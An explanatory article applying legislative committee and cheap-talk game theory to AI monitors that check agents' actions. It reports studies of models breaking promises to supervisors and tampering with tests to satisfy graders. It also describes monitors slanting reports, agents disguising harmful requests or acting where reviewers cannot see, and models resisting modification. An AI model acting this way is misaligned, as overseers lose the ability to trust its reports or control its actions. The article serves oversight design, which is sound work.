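# Delegating AI oversight to specialized monitors with their own biases

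## Layered AI oversight and the committee model

In layered oversight, specialists check an AI system's actions and report to an overseer, who has the final say. The overseer may be a person, a team or another AI system. The specialists may be human experts, but increasingly they are monitors, which are AI models that check another AI system. A specialist usually knows more than the overseer about the action under review, but may also favor a decision that the overseer would not make given the same facts. Economists and political scientists have studied this combination of expertise and bias since the 1980s, often in legislatures, where committees that know a subject advise the chamber that votes on it.

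Suppose an AI agent that maintains a company's servers proposes copying a month of access logs into a store that engineers can search for signs of a break-in. The logs contain customers' email addresses and locations. A security monitor recommends masking very little, since masked records make an intruder harder to trace, while a privacy monitor recommends masking most of the data. The engineer on duty must decide how much to mask without having read the logs. Even if both monitors have read the logs correctly, their recommendations differ because one gives more weight to catching intruders and the other to customers' privacy. The engineer's own priorities lie somewhere in between.

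Companies already run systems roughly like this. At Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, up to seven specialized AI reviewers check each proposed code change for security, performance, compliance and other issues, and a coordinator agent manages them. A simpler approach had produced many vague suggestions and false reports of syntax errors.

### Why overseers use specialists

Much of the reason for delegating oversight to AI monitors is the volume of actions to review. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer, and needs approval to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a separate reviewer agent that gives or withholds that approval. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, 720 of 10,000 actions crossed the sandbox boundary,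 and each would have interrupted someone if approval were manual. The reviewer approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, the coding agent found a safer route, and after the other three, it stopped and asked its user.

People also stop reading approval prompts when they see many of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. In a controlled study of 1,053 paid testers, experimenters replaced the text of one prompt per tester with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while an automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code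 at risk, so the 13.6% may well understate what an engineer would catch on a live system. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss. Users object more often when questions are larger and less frequent, rejecting 39% of the plans the agent proposes. This is some reason to have monitors handle the many small decisions and people handle the few that remain.

Trębacz and colleagues observe that users approve commands they do not fully understand, through "lack of expertise, reviewer fatigue, or both". They also explain that the reviewer is a separate agent because training has optimized the main agent to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. The reviewer has the narrower job of deciding whether a given action should run. This argument concerns the agents' preferences as well as their skill, but a narrow job can also bring a narrow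 view of what matters.

An *error* is a specialist's factual mistake that serves no preference. The classifier in Anthropic's study let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, but that number is not evidence that it favoured letting them through. A *bias* is a gap between the decision a specialist wants and the one the overseer would want if equally informed. A monitor can have either without the other. Better training data may fix errors, but bias gives the specialist a reason to slant its reports, a problem legislatures have long faced.

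### From the legislature to the monitor

The US House of Representatives sets its own rules by majority vote, but in the late nineteenth century it began regularly using rules that stopped its members from amending the bills its committees sent them. Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987), in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, asked why a majority would limit its own power, and argued that it does so to get better information. A committee that expects the chamber to rewrite its bills has little reason to study a subject, and some reason to be vague about what it has learned. If the chamber gives up part of its power to amend, it may get laws that are better informed but closer to what the committee wanted.

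Their example is a farm bill. An agriculture committee wants a larger rise in farm incomes than the full chamber does. Unlike the chamber, it also knows how much farmers will earn from sources other than the government. If that income will be low, the committee proposes a large subsidy, which is sensible. But the committee would like the chamber to believe the income will be low even when it won't be. The chamber knows this, so it draws only a rough inference about that income from a request for a large subsidy.

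In 1989, Gilligan and Krehbiel extended the analysis to a committee whose two members lean in opposite directions, as the two monitors do in the case of the logs. In their review of the field, *Decision-making in Committees*, Li and Suen (2009) credit the 1989 paper with first combining private information and differing preferences in the study of amendment rules.

The parts of the legislative model carry over to AI oversight as follows.

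| Legislature | AI oversight | In the case of the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Floor (the full chamber) | Overseer | The engineer on duty |
| Committee member | Specialist | The security or privacy monitor |
| Bill | The decision a specialist proposes | "Mask 60% of the fields" |
| Status quo | A fallback that stands if the overseer rejects the proposal | The existing policy on copying logs |
| Open rule | The overseer hears the specialists and may take any decision | The engineer picks any level of masking |
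| Closed rule | The overseer may only accept a specialist's proposal or keep the status quo | The engineer accepts the privacy monitor's plan or leaves the existing policy in force |

The *bill* is the specialist's proposal about what to do, which is easy to confuse with the action the AI agent originally proposed. The agent, or *overseen system*, is not a member of the legislature. Its request corresponds to the farm economy, since somebody has to work out its consequences.

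*Delegation* goes a step beyond the closed rule by letting the specialist make the decision, either freely or within limits that the overseer sets in advance. In Anthropic's auto mode, for example, a classifier approves or blocks each command on its own, but it should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address. After it blocks three commands in a row, or twenty in a session, the user takes over approvals. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems.

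Under the open rule, a specialist's proposal binds nobody, so it is only a message. Economists use the term *cheap talk* for messages that are free to send, bind nobody and cannot be checked. A monitor's report fits this definition only if the engineer can't check it. If the privacy monitor points to the log line that contains a customer's home address, the engineer can look, so the report serves as evidence. The cheap-talk model applies when the monitor returns a score based on ten million lines, which the engineer has no practical way to check before deciding.

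The predicted outcome under any of these rules is an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies and beliefs in which nobody gains by changing their own strategy. Gilligan and Krehbiel state this as three conditions. The committee's bill must be its best choice given how the floor will respond. The floor's response must be its best choice given its beliefs. The floor's beliefs must be correct about how the committee behaves.

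An example shows why the last condition matters. Suppose that the engineer accepts the privacy monitor's figure as true, and that the monitor would like 0.1 more masking than the engineer would. The monitor then does best to report 0.1 above the truth. An engineer who realises this will subtract 0.1, and the monitor then does best to add 0.2. In both cases the engineer would want to change course once the monitor has responded, so neither is an equilibrium. A prediction has to rest on behaviour that neither side would want to change.

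### The model

The worked examples all use one small model. Battaglini, Lai and colleagues (2017) used it in *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* to test the legislative theory on people in the laboratory.

The *state*, written θ, is the fact that determines the right decision. In the logs example, θ is how sensitive the logs are, from 0 to 1. The specialists know θ, but the overseer knows only that it is uniform, meaning that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The decision is a number *a*, here the amount of masking, where 0 means copying the logs untouched and 1 means masking everything. (For convenience, the mathematics allows *a* to be slightly below 0 or above 1.) The scales match, so an overseer who knew θ would choose *a* = θ.

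The overseer's loss is (a − θ)². A decision that misses by 0.1 gives a loss of 0.01, and one that misses by 0.2 gives a loss of 0.04, four times as much. A specialist's loss is (a − θ − b)², where b is its bias, so it prefers the decision θ + b. If the privacy monitor has b = 0.1 and the logs warrant masking of 0.5, it prefers 0.6. A security monitor with b = −0.1 would prefer 0.4. For an AI model, "prefers" means only that its reports push toward that decision, whether or not the model has desires in any richer sense.

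Gilligan and Krehbiel use the same setup in different notation. The outcome of a law is x = p + ω, where p is the policy and ω is a random term that only the committee can learn, and the floor wants x to be zero. Substituting θ for ω and a for −p turns the floor's loss, x², into (a − θ)². One difference is that their committee must accept a lower payoff to learn ω, whereas the specialists here know the state from the start.

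The overseer's average loss splits into two parts. Write E for an average and Var for a variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Then

E[(a − θ)²] = Var(a − θ) + (E[a − θ])².

The first term, the *informational loss*, measures how far decisions fail to track the state. The second, the *distributional loss*, measures how far decisions are shifted, on average, toward someone else's preference. For example, suppose the engineer has four requests and, on a monitor's advice, uses only two levels of masking, 0.4 for the less sensitive logs and 0.8 for the more sensitive ones.

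| State θ | Decision a | Gap a − θ | Overseer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.1 | 0.02 |

On average the engineer masks 0.1 too much, so the distributional loss is 0.1², or 0.01. The gaps differ from that average by 0.1 in each direction, so the informational loss is also 0.01. The two losses add up to the 0.02 in the table.

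The two parts of the loss have different remedies. An engineer who noticed the pattern could mask 0.1 less every time, using 0.3 and 0.7. The gaps would then be 0.1, −0.1, 0.1 and −0.1, and the average loss would drop to 0.01. This correction removes the distributional part and requires no new knowledge about any particular log. The rest will shrink only if the engineer can tell a log at 0.2 from one at 0.4. An overseer who understands how the specialists behave and is free to choose any decision can make the same kind of correction, and so suffers no distributional loss. Battaglini and colleagues note that this holds in every open-rule equilibrium they consider. Distributional loss appears when the overseer gives up some of that freedom.

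The specialist's loss splits in the same way, into Var(a − θ) + (E[a − θ] − b)². The variance term is identical in both formulas. For a privacy monitor with b = 0.1, the average shift in the table would be ideal, but the monitor would still lose 0.01 because decisions track the facts only roughly. The overseer and the specialist both benefit when decisions follow the facts more closely, and they disagree only about the average shift. Without that common interest, a biased specialist would have no reason to tell the overseer anything true.

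An overseer with no information does best by always choosing the midpoint, a = 1/2. The average shift is then zero, and the loss is the variance of a uniform number between 0 and 1, which is 1/12, or about 0.083. Using specialists is worthwhile only if it brings the loss below this baseline. If the engineer could learn from a reliable test only whether θ lies in the upper or the lower half, the engineer would choose 0.75 or 0.25, and the loss would fall to 1/48, a quarter of the baseline. An engineer who instead handed the whole decision to a monitor with b = 0.1 would get a = θ + 0.1 every time. The informational loss would be zero, leaving only a distributional loss of 0.01, about an eighth of the baseline.

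The model makes two simplifying assumptions that often won't hold in real oversight. First, it treats states as uniformly distributed, which real states seldom are. The reviewer that Trębacz and colleagues describe approves about 99% of the requests that reach it, which suggests that the danger levels in that traffic cluster near zero. An overseer who knows this starts with much less uncertainty than 1/12 implies, and the danger comes from the rare request at the far end. Second, the loss is symmetrical, so masking 0.2 too much adds the same loss as masking 0.2 too little. Someone guarding against an irreversible leak would weigh those two errors very differently. The numbers are therefore useful for comparing arrangements, but they don't estimate the risk in any real deployment.

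### How far the model applies

The transfer from legislatures to monitors is an analogy that serious researchers support, and most of the formal work is new. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, lists economic theory among the fields from which it hopes to draw methods for aligning AI. In *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, an agenda also posted in August 2025 as *Research Areas in Economic Theory and Game Theory*, the institute asks how AI models will choose what to reveal as they become more strategic. It expects useful insights from areas including cheap talk and delegation. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first funding round drew more than 800 applications, and the total available has reached £27 million. One of the 60 grants went to a project on mechanism and information design. That project produced Bergemann, Koh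 and Morris (2026), *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, which uses the same squared losses and includes a monitor that may itself be biased.

A research agenda describes what its funders hope to find. Applying the legislative results to monitors depends on four assumptions, any of which may be false for a given monitor.

**Stable preferences.** In the model, b is a fixed number. A legislator's leanings change slowly, but a developer can alter a monitor's with another round of training. UK AISI's agenda points out that, unlike in most of the economic literature, an AI sender's preferences can change in response to its own earlier messages. It adds that a model aware of its training may act to avoid modification. Even without retraining, a monitor's leaning may shift with its instructions, so a value of b measured under one prompt may not hold under another.

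**Strategic reporting.** Current language models do not seem to report strategically by default, although the theory predicts that a biased specialist will send whatever message serves it best. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as the specialist in this game. Each model saw the state, its assigned bias and the payoffs, and then sent a message. The messages were almost exactly the state plus the bias, so a reader who knew the bias could work out the state, whereas the theory predicts vague messages that get vaguer as the bias grows. On a scale where 1 means full disclosure, the messages scored about 0.82 at a bias of 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the most informative equilibrium. Telling the models to maximize their own payoff made little difference. But when the prompt disclosed how many intervals the equilibrium has, the reasoning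 models stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, so they can play strategically when prompted. The models were given their bias as a number in the prompt, and a bias that a monitor picked up in training might affect its reports quite differently.

The committee model assumes that monitors know the state θ exactly, but real monitors make errors. The Codex reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped, for instance by weakening security settings, and let the rest through. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that an AI model hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not look. In the committee model's terms, such a monitor observes θ imperfectly, so part of the informational loss would remain even if it reported everything it saw.

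Gilligan and Krehbiel assume that the floor knows what the committee wants. This is reasonable for an agriculture committee, whose members have voting records and farming districts, but a new monitor has no record or constituency that would reveal its bias. *Friend or Foe* (2025) drops the assumption and studies a designer who receives cheap-talk messages from an AI that may or may not share the designer's aims. Unknown bias is a problem even with the transparent reporters that Hasani Balyani and colleagues found. If a monitor always announces the state plus its bias, a report of 0.6 could mean a state of 0.6 from a monitor with no bias, or 0.5 from one with a bias of 0.1. An overseer who knows the bias can subtract it to recover the state, but one who doesn't must measure it first.

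## What counts as a monitor's bias

People use "bias" to mean at least four different things, so an overseer who wants to measure a monitor's bias has to decide which to look for. Any of them could lead a privacy monitor to ask for too much masking. Suppose the engineer's logs have a sensitivity of θ = 0.5, so a fully informed engineer would mask half the data.

### Four things called bias

The monitor may have a *preference* for a different decision. It reads the logs correctly but still recommends 0.6. More facts won't change the recommendation, because the monitor already has the relevant ones.

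A monitor may instead make a *systematic error*. Suppose it mistakes scrambled email addresses for readable ones, and so rates every log's sensitivity 0.1 too high. It also recommends 0.6, but would recommend 0.5 if somebody fixed the mistake.

A *narrow remit* can have a similar effect. A monitor instructed to consider only customers' privacy will recommend masking everything, whatever the logs contain. Similarly, a security monitor that gives no weight to usefulness would block every action. Most remits are less extreme. Suppose the monitor gives weight w to masking everything and the remaining weight to the engineer's own goal, so that its loss is w(a − 1)² + (1 − w)(a − θ)². Its preferred value is then a = θ + w(1 − θ). With w = 0.2, this is 0.28 when θ is 0.1, 0.6 when θ is 0.5, and 0.92 when θ is 0.9, so the excess masking falls from 0.18 to 0.1 to 0.02 as θ rises.

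A monitor's narrow scope does little harm if the engineer asks the right question. A monitor that knows only about privacy can give a good answer to "how sensitive are these logs?", and the engineer can then weigh privacy against security. The same monitor gives a poor answer to "how much should we mask?" because that also depends on security.

Finally, many monitors only raise a flag or stay silent, and their *threshold* for flagging may be stricter or laxer than the overseer would choose. If the engineer wants a warning above 0.5 and the monitor flags anything above 0.4, logs at 0.45 trigger an unwanted flag. This difference can result from the monitor's preferences. When the only options are to mask everything or nothing, a specialist with bias b prefers masking whenever θ + b is above 1/2, so a bias of 0.1 produces a threshold of 0.4. The same threshold could also come from a line in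 the prompt written without much thought.

| Kind of bias | What the monitor does | What would correct it | Does the committee model describe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | Recommends 0.6, knowing that θ is 0.5 | Changing what the monitor favors | Yes, with b = 0.1 |
| Systematic error | Recommends 0.6, having read θ as 0.6 | Fixing the misreading | No, since its specialists know θ |
| Narrow remit | Recommends 0.6 if w = 0.2, or 1 if w = 1 | Asking for the fact instead of a decision | Partly, since the gap varies with θ |
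| Threshold | Flags everything above 0.4 | Moving the cut-off | Only if a preference sets the cut-off |

### What an overseer can subtract

The cause of the extra 0.1 often matters less to the engineer than whether it is known and constant. If it is, the engineer can subtract it equally well whether it comes from a misreading or a preference.

If the engineer knows only that the offset is either 0 or 0.1, with equal probability, the best correction is to subtract 0.05. The decision is then off by 0.05 either way, for a loss of 0.0025. Reports near the ends of the scale can reveal the offset, so the average loss is slightly lower. In general, the remaining loss is about Var(b), the variance of the engineer's uncertainty about the offset. The engineer can reduce this variance by averaging the gap between report and truth over old logs whose true sensitivity is now known.

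That method fails with a strategic monitor, which exaggerates more once the engineer starts subtracting its bias, so the old cases no longer show how it reports. It might also report accurately on the cases it expects someone to check. The difference between preference and error matters here, because a misreading doesn't grow when someone corrects for it.

### Offsets and thresholds in AI judges

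Most measurements of this kind come from AI judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers. Monitors do a similar job on actions. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models rate about 500 sentences each for how positive or how toxic they were, and compared the results with human annotators' ratings. On a scale from 1 to 7, the models' ratings were offset by an average of only 0.11 points, up or down. But a small average offset can hide large errors on single items. For sentiment, the offset averaged 0.07, while the typical rating was off by 0.37.

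The offset also depended on the prompt. Changing the rating scale alone could shift it by up to 0.93 points. On a scale from −3 to 3, judges rated sentences an average of 0.31 points more toxic than people did, perhaps because the judges read zero as "neutral" rather than as the middle of the scale. An overseer could measure and subtract any of these offsets, but would have to measure again after rewriting the prompt.

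For monitors that only flag or pass, signal detection theory separates skill from threshold. Let H be the share of bad cases that a monitor flags and FA the share of good cases that it flags by mistake. The function z turns each share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. In the notation of *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), sensitivity and criterion are then

d′ = z(H) − z(FA) and c = −½(z(H) + z(FA)).

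A higher d′ means the monitor tells good cases from bad ones more reliably. A lower c means it flags more readily. Suppose one monitor flags 90% of the bad cases and 20% of the good ones, while another flags 80% and 10%. Both have a d′ of about 2.12, and they differ only in c, which is −0.22 for the first and 0.22 for the second. If half the cases are bad, both are right 85% of the time, although the first produces twice as many false alarms.

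Instructions can move a monitor's threshold a lot. In the tests in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), replacing a strict rubric with a lenient one changed between 32% and 70.5% of verdicts, depending on the model, and at least 99% of the changes went from "unsafe" to "safe". An overseer who wants to set the threshold can therefore use the rubric to move it. The overseer can also ask for a graded score and apply the cut-off themselves, as *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) recommends. That paper also proves that the judge with the higher reported sensitivity at its default threshold can be the worse judge once both judges' thresholds can be adjusted.

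A monitor's threshold can also shift unintentionally. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked five models to accept or reject an AI assistant's restaurant recommendations, given the user's criteria and a set of reviews. They varied the assistant's account of how it had checked its work, from no account to a long list of steps. The models rejected nearly all the bad recommendations regardless of the account, but long accounts made some models reject good ones too. In the most susceptible model, the false alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%. The two Anthropic models in the test barely changed. Labeling each review with the restaurant it described removed much of the effect, but not all. The models could always see the evidence of each mistake, so the experiment can't show what a long account does when an error is hidden.

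The susceptible models' threshold moved when they read a longer account, though it would be odd to say that they preferred rejection more. An overseer who had measured the threshold on short accounts would have applied the wrong correction to long ones.

### Family preference and position bias

Some biases depend on whose work the monitor is reviewing, which is a more direct problem for oversight. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges favor answers from their own model family. They used four families that anyone can download: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family answered 194 prompts, and a judge from each family compared every pair of answers in both orders, making 9,312 judgments in total. No judge graded its own answers.

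Awuni and colleagues measured favoritism by comparing how much support different judges gave the same answers. Yi's answers, for example, got 49.7% support from the Yi judge and 42.1% on average from the other three. On this measure, all four families benefited from a judge of their own, by between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points, and by 6.7 overall. A simpler measure is how much more support a judge gives its own family than it gives the others, but this also reflects the quality of the answers. On that measure, the Qwen judge looked heavily biased, at 16 points, and the Yi judge looked neutral, but Qwen's answers were also the strongest and Yi's the weakest. Across the four families, the simpler measure had a correlation of 0.95 with quality.

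The effect remained when the researchers controlled for which answer human raters thought was better. On average, judges assigned each token of same-family text about twice the probability they assigned to tokens of text from other families, and adjusting for this familiarity cut the estimated effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues point out that familiarity may not be the cause, since something else could both make an answer more predictable and lead the judge to favor it.

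This looks more like a systematic error than a preference for favoring models from the same family. An overseer should still expect some leniency when a monitor checks an agent from its own family, and can estimate it the same way, by having monitors from other families score the same actions. The effect may well differ from 6.7 points, because the study covered chat answers rather than risky actions and its models are about two years old.

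Position bias is an even clearer case of bias with no preference behind it. In the same experiment, swapping the order of two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs, and in 78.8% for the Gemma judge. Inconsistency alone can't explain rates this high, because a judge that picks the answer it prefers with probability p each time, independently, will change its verdict with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. A judge that ignores content and picks whichever answer comes first with probability q will change its verdict with probability q² + (1 − q)², which matches Gemma's figure when q is about 0.88.

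More capable judges have less of this bias. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested eight judges on 419 deliberately tricky comparisons. Swapping the order changed 32% of verdicts from the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, but only 11.7% to 14.7% of those from the four MiniMax models. Across the eight judges, the correlation between accuracy and the rate of changed verdicts was −0.957. This correlation is strong, but it comes from one dataset and two model families, and the newest MiniMax model was at the top of the MiniMax range, at 14.7%.

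An overseer can cancel pure position bias without knowing its size by having the judge compare each pair of answers in both orders and averaging the verdicts. This loses some information, because a pair with opposite verdicts becomes a tie even if the judge had a real preference between the answers. Adding more judges is less dependable, since their errors tend to be correlated.

### Training as a source of preference

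So far the evidence points mostly to misreadings and movable thresholds, but training can produce something closer to a preference. In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually automated, scores a model's outputs, and training reinforces whatever scores well. The model may learn to do what its developers intended, or it may learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, which researchers call *reward-seeking*. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior.

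In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained models to believe that the grader and OpenAI's leadership wanted different things. They used an early and a late version from one training run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were swapped. Both copies then took on a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish the task only by breaking the promise.

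| Version of o3 | Promises broken when it believed the grader rewards task completion | Promises broken when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The documents need to contrast what the grader likes with what users like. If they had said only that the grader likes something, the model might have assumed that users like it too, and satisfied the grader while trying to please users.

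The researchers found the same trend in trivial matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the models increasingly sided with the grader over users or leadership, while their preference between users and leadership changed comparatively little. Training on cheating strengthened the tendency. The average shift toward the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points in a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to tamper with its tests, compared with 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points.

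These experiments tested models doing coding tasks, not monitors, and the evidence on how reward-seeking grows comes from a single training run. But developers can train monitors in the same way. If a monitor's grader penalizes missed attacks more heavily than false alarms, a reward-seeking monitor would learn to flag too much, even if it is instructed to balance the two. The overseen system may also be reward-seeking, and Højmark and colleagues count a deployed monitor as one kind of grader that such a system might try to satisfy.

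A bias from this source would be hard to subtract because it would depend on what the monitor believes about its grader. The monitor could show one offset in a test that resembles its training and a different one in use. Asking the monitor directly may not help either. Højmark and colleagues used training to instill the beliefs, partly because a capable model may treat a grader's preference stated in its prompt as a test and respond with whatever it thinks the testers want.

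### Human reviewers

Replacing the monitor with a human expert doesn't remove these problems. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people checking an AI model's answers to hard questions about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. The participants knew the model was usually, but not always, right. In the first study, 192 people questioned the model before giving a final answer. They were right 71% of the time, while the model was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better to always accept its answer.

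In the second study, 106 freelancers read the model's answer to each of 48 questions and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Their confidence in the answer rose after the research even when the answer was wrong, as it also did in a group that earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Ten other people did the research without seeing an AI answer and were right 73% of the time, about as often as those who had seen one.

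Confirmation bias is systematic but has no fixed direction. It pulls a reviewer toward whichever answer came first, so an overseer can't correct for it by subtracting a constant. Having the reviewer record a judgment before seeing the monitor's is more promising. Showing people arguments for both answers may also help. In the first study, this made them more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, but not more accurate overall.

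Experts may also care about looking competent. *Delegation to a Group* (Fehrler and Janas, 2021) models experts who care only about this. Competent experts can always find out which of two decisions is right, and the others only sometimes can. An expert who says "I don't know" therefore reveals a lack of competence. A wrong guess reveals it too, but a guess might be right, so an expert who doesn't know the answer always guesses.

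Suppose half of all experts are competent and always find the answer, the rest find it half the time, and searching takes no effort. A quarter of experts then have to guess, and any one expert is right 87.5% of the time. Consulting a second expert separately doesn't improve accuracy, because when the two disagree the overseer can't tell which one guessed. If experts could admit ignorance, the overseer would have to guess only when both lacked the answer, or one time in sixteen, and would be right 96.9% of the time.

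Fehrler and Janas show that such experts can be honest with each other in private, when the overseer sees only the group's decision. In their laboratory experiment, uninformed experts were more honest in groups, and groups decided correctly more often. Even so, more than 60% of participants acting as overseer chose to consult the experts one by one.

These experts don't care whether the answer is A or B, so their bias in the committee model, b, is zero. Information is still lost because they care about how they look. A reward-seeking monitor would be in a similar position. If its grader gives no credit for "I can't tell", it has an incentive to guess, and the overseer will have trouble telling its guesses from its knowledge.

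### Whether a language model has preferences

Some readers will object that a language model produces text but has no preferences, and that saying it "wants" something assumes a motive nobody has observed. If they are right, a theory of how people with goals use information strategically might not apply to monitors.

Bergemann and colleagues offer a reply that doesn't depend on what goes on inside the model. Economists often treat a preference as a summary of choices. If an agent's choices are stable and coherent, we can describe them *as if* the agent were maximizing some quantity, whether or not it has a goal. Bergemann and colleagues compare this approach to that of an auctioneer, who can raise revenue without understanding how the brain produces a bid.

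The reply works only if the choices are coherent, and there is some evidence that they are. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) asked seven language models to choose between pairs of outcomes concerning religions, animals, countries and policies. For each model and subject, a single ranking fitted to some of the choices correctly predicted 94.4% of the others on average. But the paper also finds a gap between these preferences and the models' behavior, so a ranking from a questionnaire may predict little about how a monitor will act when deployed.

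Under the "as if" reading, an overseer can test for bias by checking whether a single value of b fits the monitor's reports across many cases, without answering questions about the monitor's mind. A judge that always picks the first answer fails this test, because its choice reverses when the answers are swapped and no single ranking fits both choices. A monitor whose offset changes with the rating scale passes only while the scale stays the same. A monitor that passes may still not report strategically, and the models that Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested mostly did not.

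## Advice from one biased specialist

In the simplest arrangement, the engineer consults only the privacy monitor. The monitor knows θ, both sides know its bias is 0.1, and the engineer may choose any level of masking after reading its report. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much such a report can convey. In equilibrium, the specialist reveals only which of several intervals contains the state. A larger bias b means fewer and wider intervals, and in the model used here the report conveys nothing once b reaches 1/4.

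### Why exact reports fail

Exact figures can't be believed in equilibrium, because whatever amount the engineer subtracts, the monitor does best to add 0.1 more.

A vague report can be believable where an exact one isn't, because the monitor can't exaggerate slightly. Say the monitor reports only "low" or "high", and the engineer masks 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". For a log at 0.2, the monitor wants masking of 0.3. "Low" leads to 0.15 less than that and "high" leads to 0.35 more, so it reports "low".

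"Low" means that θ lies between 0 and 0.3, so the engineer chooses the midpoint, 0.15, as the best guess. "High" means that θ lies between 0.3 and 1, so the engineer chooses 0.65. The monitor switches from "low" to "high" at θ = 0.3, where its ideal decision is 0.4, halfway between the engineer's two choices. Neither side gains by changing, so this is an equilibrium.

### How long the intervals are

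The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let t be the boundary between two neighboring intervals, the lower one of length ℓ and the upper one of length ℓ′. The engineer responds with the midpoints, t − ℓ/2 and t + ℓ′/2, and the point halfway between those two decisions is t + (ℓ′ − ℓ)/4. A monitor that finds the state exactly at t wants t + b. It must be indifferent between the two reports, or the boundary would lie somewhere else, so t + b has to be that halfway point. Therefore

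ℓ′ = ℓ + 4b.

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. If there are N intervals and the first has length ℓ₁, their lengths add up to 1 when

Nℓ₁ + 2bN(N − 1) = 1.

The first interval must have a positive length, so N intervals can exist only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. With b = 0.1, that expression is 0.4 for two intervals and 1.2 for three, so there can be at most two, with lengths 0.3 and 0.7. With b = 0.2, the maximum is still two, but the lengths are 0.1 and 0.9. At b = 1/4, the expression reaches 1 for two intervals and the first would have zero length, so the engineer learns nothing and masks 1/2 every time.

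The engineer's squared error averages ℓ²/12 within an interval of length ℓ. The state falls in that interval with probability ℓ, so the expected loss is the sum of ℓ³/12 over the intervals. For b = 0.1 this is (0.027 + 0.343)/12, or about 0.031. For b = 0.2 it is (0.001 + 0.729)/12, or about 0.061.

| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Boundaries between them | Engineer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
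| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.003 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 0.013 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.01, 0.35 | 0.026 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.031 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.035 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None | 0.083 |

All of this loss is informational. At b = 0.1, it is about three times the 0.01 the engineer would lose by letting the monitor decide.

The monitor is also worse off. Its loss is the engineer's loss plus b², or about 0.041 at b = 0.1. If it could commit to reporting θ exactly, its loss would be only 0.01. So about a quarter of its loss comes from the difference in priorities, and the rest comes from not being believable. But a promise to report exactly doesn't help if the engineer can't check whether the monitor keeps it.

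The table shows the best case for each bias. Equilibria with fewer intervals also exist, including one in which the monitor's reports are unrelated to the logs and the engineer ignores them. Economists usually focus on the most informative equilibrium, since both sides lose least there. (The original proof that such equilibria exist in general contained some incorrect statements. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected it, and the theorem stands.)

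### Coarse risk ratings

Many monitors return a risk score from 1 to 10 or from 0 to 100. The theory implies that a biased monitor's scale has fewer meaningful grades than numbers. With b = 0.1, the monitor could use every score from 0 to 100, but in equilibrium the engineer would learn only whether θ is above or below 0.3. Three meaningful grades require a bias below 1/12 (about 0.083), and five require one below 0.025. Ten require a bias below about 0.006, and very few pairs of reviewers agree that closely on what to do.

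When a monitor leans toward more masking, its "low" rating covers a narrower range than its "high" rating and is therefore more informative. For a security monitor with b = −0.1, which leans toward less masking, the boundary is at 0.7 and "high" is the more precise rating. An engineer with little time should pay most attention when a monitor recommends the opposite of what it usually favors.

The engineer can't fix this by defining the grades more neatly. Suppose the instructions define "high" as 0.5 or above, and the engineer masks 0.25 after "low" and 0.75 after "high". The monitor can bring the masking closer to its preferred level by reporting "high" for anything above 0.4. If the engineer notices and switches to 0.2 and 0.7, the monitor's cut-off drops to 0.35. The next adjustment lowers it to 0.325, and it eventually settles at 0.3. The engineer's loss is then 0.031, compared with 0.021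 if the monitor had used the original grades honestly.

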